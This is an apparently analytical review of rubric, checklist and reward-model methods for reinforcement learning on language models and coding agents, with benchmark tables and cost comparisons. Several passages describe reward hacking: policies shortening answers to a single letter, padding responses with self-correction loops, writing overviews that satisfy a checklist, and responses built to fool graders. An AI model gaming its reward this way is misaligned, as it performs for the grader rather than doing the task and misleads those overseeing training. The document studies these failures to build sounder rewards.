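An open-ended task becomes checkable if the policy only has to choose between finished answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, use datasets that pair each prompt with a better and a worse response. They show the policy the prompt and the two responses, which are randomly ordered. The policy reasons about them and puts its final answer, A or B, in a box. A program then compares that letter with the dataset's label.

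The model's choice can be compared exactly with the label, but the label is still someone's opinion about which response is better. A random guess also earns credit half the time. Zhang and colleagues dropped questions that the untrained policy got right more than 85% of the time but kept those it always got wrong, some of which may be mislabeled.

When the policy trained only on choices, its responses became very short, probably because a single letter could earn the full reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a 5% sample of ordinary prompts, for which the policy writes a response and a reward model grades it. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaged over seven benchmarks for chat, creative writing and following instructions.

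| Training | Source of the ordinary prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.66 |
| Reward model only | Preference datasets | 33.85 |
| Choices plus 5% ordinary prompts | Preference datasets | 35.60 |
| Reward model only | General prompts | 37.47 |
| Choices plus 5% ordinary prompts | General prompts | 40.76 |

With the same prompts, training on choices scored 1.75 points higher than training with the reward model. The paper's headline gain of 3.29 points comes from comparing the last two rows, where the prompts also differ. One policy trained on about 20,000 general prompts, and the other on choice questions plus about 1,000 general prompts. Those 1,000 prompts seem to matter a lot, because changing only their source raised the score from 35.60 to 40.76. Without a run on those 1,000 prompts alone, we can't tell how much the choice questions contributed.

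The average is also a little odd because it mixes ten-point scales with percentages. Nearly half of the 3.29-point gain comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.78 to 39.41.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one without sampling new responses. The resulting model scored only 33.77. The policy may therefore learn more from reasoning about the choice than from the labels alone, although the DPO run also lacked ordinary prompts.

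The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model without built-in long reasoning. Its average was 0.50 points higher than with the reward model, but its AlpacaEval score was lower (45.47 compared with 48.30). Learning to choose probably helps some models write, but they still need practice at writing. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a rubric.

### A program for some criteria and a judge for the rest

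DeepSeek and the Qwen3 developers chose a grading method for each kind of task, with rules for mathematics and reward models for general requests. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose a grading method for each rubric criterion. They use this approach, called RLR³, to train models that answer questions about images.

Suppose the image shows a departure board and the question asks when the next train to Leeds leaves. One criterion might require the time 14:35, and another might require an explanation of how the policy found the right row. To grade the time, a language model extracts it from the response and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model doesn't see the correct value during extraction, so it can't copy it. The same language model judges the explanation and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. It doesn't see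 the image for either criterion, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit the policy for it.

RLR³ also marks some criteria as essential. A response that fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, gets a reward of zero. Otherwise its reward is the weighted sum of its scores. If the bicarbonate rubric had marked the safe dose as essential, the response with the dangerous dose would have received a reward of zero.

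Before applying this rule, RLR³ stretches the scores within each group. If every rollout is above the pass mark on a criterion, the scores are spread from 0.5 to 1, so raw scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.79 and 0.5. This helps when a text-similarity program gives almost every rollout a high score. But the stretching can be very strict. A rollout that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria gets zero if another rollout scores 0.98 on both, because any score below the group's best now counts as partly met.

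Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets, once with RLR³ and once with a reward for the final answer only. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Final answer only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

RLR³ scored higher each time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Its best policy gained 4.7 points over the untrained model, but a policy trained on the same dataset by checking only the final answer gained 3.9. Several frontier models wrote the rubrics, so RLR³ also used information that the other method lacked. Yu and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of every run by its average on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores.

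Their audit of the grader shows more about why programs help. They created 1,000 bad responses and measured how often the grader mistakenly gave them credit, with and without the program.

| Response | With the program | Judge only |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Designed to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

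The grader graded 95.0% of ordinary responses correctly with the program and 95.3% without it. A developer who tested only ordinary responses would have had no reason to keep the program.

The grader can still be fooled when a program checks the criteria. Responses designed to fool it got false credit 21.4% of the time on criteria checked by a program, compared with 13.7% on criteria left to the judge. An exact comparison can't help much if the language model extracts the wrong thing. These rates don't show that judges are safer, though, because the two sets of criteria differ.

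### Wrong steps behind right answers

Math problems already have answer keys, so a rubric is useful there only if it measures something the key doesn't. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* used a judge to check each reasoning step in about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, exactly half contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all their steps were wrong. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Grading by the answer key rewards the wrong steps in solutions with a right answer and penalizes the right steps in solutions with a wrong one.

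A rubric that produces one score for the whole response has the same problem, because GRPO still gives every token the same advantage. The step-wise method has the judge assign each criterion to a particular step. It then compares that step's score with the scores for the same-numbered step in the other rollouts. For a token in step $k$, the advantage is

$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{answer}} + \frac{d_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

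where $d_k$ is the step's rubric score, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for that step across the group. Suppose a rollout has the right answer and an advantage of +1, but its second step is 1.5 standard deviations worse than the others' second steps. The tokens in that step get −0.5, so training discourages them even though the answer was right. One weakness is that step 2 of one solution may do something quite different from step 2 of another.

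GPT-5 wrote the criteria by solving each problem several times and comparing its right and wrong solutions. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answer, GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Final answer, DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric for the whole response | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Final answer and step-wise rubric | 72.5% | 75.8% |

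The step-wise runs used the settings of DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, so DAPO is the right baseline. The step-wise rubric gained 5.3 and 3.5 points over DAPO. The gains over ordinary GRPO are 14 points each, but most of that comes from DAPO's better training recipe.

The answer-only policies also trained without GPT-5's knowledge of the problems, which the rubrics contain. The comparison between the two rubric methods is cleaner. Step-wise scoring came out 2.9 to 4.3 points ahead even when both methods used only one type of criterion. Without the prompt that makes the policy number its steps, accuracy fell to 67.9%, about the same as DAPO.

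There is less evidence that the reasoning itself improved. On one attempt at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 14 of the step-wise policy's right answers had entirely correct steps, while only two of the whole-response policy's 12 right answers had a flawed step.

The paper also attributes a form of reward hacking to whole-response rubrics, in which the policy keeps rechecking its work to earn more credit. The policy trained with these rubrics got stuck in loops in 48.1% of responses, compared with 26.5% for the step-wise policy. But the untrained model looped in 56.8% of responses by the same measure, so the rubric can't have caused all of the looping. Self-correction phrases are clearer evidence of a problem. Their average number per response rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with whole-response rubrics and 14.8 with step-wise ones. The step-wise method still leaves an incentive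 to exploit the judge's errors, because a step that the judge wrongly scores highly gets a higher advantage.

### Rubrics for coding agents

A test suite gives a coding agent one result at the end of a long attempt. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues ask whether a rubric can partly replace the test suite without running any code. An agent explores the software project and writes criteria that refer to its actual files and functions. A judge then grades each patch, or proposed code change, against those criteria.

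Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics to pick the best of 16 patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. With patches written by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, this solved 54.2% of the problems, compared with 49.0% when picking with model-written tests and 39.6% when picking at random. A problem counted as solved if the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Some patches passed the hidden tests but got low rubric scores. GPT-5 reviewed such cases and classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, mostly for identifying a missed root cause or unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too specific about how to fix the bug, or in conflict with the task. A rubric can therefore catch bugs that the tests miss, but using it as a reward would also penalize many good patches.

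Using a rubric score to pick a patch is easier than training on it, because the policy can't adapt to the rubric during selection. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training to future work and list reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, trained with rubrics. They first collected complete attempts at each task and ran the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and wrote criteria that distinguished them, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing anything. Yao and colleagues kept only the criteria that improved agreement with the test results. They also tuned the criteria's weights, which raised agreement on held-out pairs of attempts from 66% to 73%.

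Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on 250 tasks in each of three splits of SWE-bench Verified. During training, the agent stopped after 40 turns and a judge graded the unfinished attempt, so no tests were needed. They compared this method with training on test results.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 44.5% |
| Tests, learning from the whole attempt | 49.7% |
| Tests, learning from the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
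| Rubric, attempt stopped after 40 turns | 51.6% |

Restricting the updates to the first 40 turns made no difference by itself (second and third rows). The rubric's 1.9-point lead is less certain than it looks, because the reported intervals of about one point cover only repeated testing of the same policies. Another training run could easily give a different result.

During training, the rubric ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the policy trained on the rubric passed the tests slightly more often than the one trained on the tests. One reason is that the rubric gave feedback on more tasks. In 34.3% of the groups of attempts at the same task, every attempt got the same test result, so the policy learned nothing from those groups, while the rubric method skipped only 9.9%. Some disagreements may also be harmless,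 since an attempt can be sensible for its first 40 turns and still fail.

Rubrics can produce ties too. Yao and colleagues tried Raghavendra and colleagues' method with the newer Qwen 3.6 27B, which wrote its own rubrics. Several attempts shared the top score on 88.8% of the tasks, and picking an attempt by its rubric score solved 65.6% of them, compared with 64.5% when picking at random.

### Checklists against reward models

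For general requests, the usual alternative to a rubric is a reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 130,000 real user instructions. For each instruction, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, then wrote two responses to the instruction.

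The 72B model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item. Where a short program could check the item, Viswanathan and colleagues averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most and trained the policy on them with DPO. For comparison, they also chose the better responses using two reward models and the same 72B judge without a checklist. All grading was finished before training, so the policy could not adapt to the grader as it could with GRPO.

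| Who chose the better response | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

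The first three benchmarks test whether the policy follows detailed instructions, and the checklist did best on all of them. It was also the only method that improved every score. But Skywork did better than the checklist on the two general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues overstate these results when they cite the paper as evidence that checklists "consistently" outperform reward models.

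The checklist did much worse on RewardBench, which measures how often a grader prefers the right response in a fixed set of pairs. It was right on 71.4% of the safety pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, and on 88.5% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 98.1%. So the less accurate grader trained the policy that followed instructions best. This may be partly because the two sets of benchmarks measure different things. The checklist's largest deficit was in safety, which none of the five training benchmarks tests. On difficult chat questions it scored 80.7%, behind Skywork's 89.9% but ahead of ArmoRM's 76.8%.

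That can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork was more accurate on chat as well and still made the policy worse at FollowBench. Also, this policy didn't write the response pairs in RewardBench. In training, the grader has to tell apart two responses from the same 7B model, and a grader that prefers better-sounding text overall may miss which one ignored part of the request. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

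In early experiments with checklists, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added to every checklist an item requiring the response to address the request directly. The trained policy scored 72.8 on FollowBench when the 72B model wrote the checklists from the instruction alone, and 75.3 when that model had also seen possible failures.

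### Does combining the signals help?

An experiment has to test each part of a mixture alone to show that the mixture beats both. Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ only with the answer check, so their experiment doesn't meet this standard. In a study at the investment company Vanguard, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) also didn't test each part alone, although they controlled most other things well. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite questions for a search engine, and changed only the reward while keeping the data, policy and training budget the same.

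| Reward | Answer found in the top three results | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | – |
| 1 if the search finds the answer, otherwise 0 | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Graded score for the search results | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| Graded score and rubric | 74.00% | 44.6% |

The rubric has four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and numbers in the question. They are based on experts' explanations of about 100 rewrites. Adding the rubric to the search score improved the results by 2 points but hardly changed the number of groups with differing rewards, so the benefit probably came from what the criteria reward and not just from more varied scores. The exact weight of the rubric made little difference. But nobody trained a policy with the rubric alone, so it might have done just as well without the search score.

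In tests by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy scored 73.6 on FollowBench when only programs graded the items, 73.8 when only the judge did, and 75.3 when both did. Strangely, adding programs to the judge lowered the score for format constraints, which programs check best, from 68.7 to 64.0, and raised the score for content constraints from 55.2 to 66.4. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

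The result also reversed when training started from the base model, which had not learned to follow instructions. The model scored 51.7 on FollowBench when trained with both graders and 55.3 with the judge alone. On Arena-Hard, it scored 19.4 with both and 23.1 with the judge alone. Combining the graders can help, but these experiments don't show that it generally does.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that using a simple combination of generated tests and rubrics to choose among patches gave better patches than using either alone. This is encouraging for coding, where the two seem to miss different bugs. But this result is again about choosing among finished patches, so a policy trained on the combination might still learn to write bad patches that score well on both.

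### What the extra grading costs

Even the better comparisons rarely give both methods the same amount of compute for grading. Viswanathan and colleagues took 25 scores from the 72B judge for every checklist item, which took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Training the policy on the same kind of machine took about three hours. Taking five scores instead cut the grading time to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. A reward model processes each response only once, so with the same compute it could have compared many more responses per instruction. Nobody has tested whether that would close the gap.

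For code, whether rubrics or tests are cheaper depends on how many patches are graded per problem. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, writing a rubric cost about $0.25 per problem and writing tests cost $0.50. Grading a patch cost $0.003 with the rubric and $0.001 with the tests. The rubric is cheaper for choosing among 16 patches, at $0.29 compared with $0.52. At these rounded prices, the tests become cheaper after about 130 patches for the same problem, which a training run with 16 rollouts per prompt would reach after eight passes through the data. If a project already has good tests, they are cheaper than a rubric from the first patch.

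Yao and colleagues report that their rubric method used 52.7% fewer tokens during training than test rewards did, even after counting the judge's tokens. That figure excludes the tokens used for the earlier attempts that they ran to completion and tested, and for GPT-5.6 Sol's work on the criteria. A developer who trains on the same tasks many times can reuse this work, but for a single run the reduction could be much smaller or disappear.
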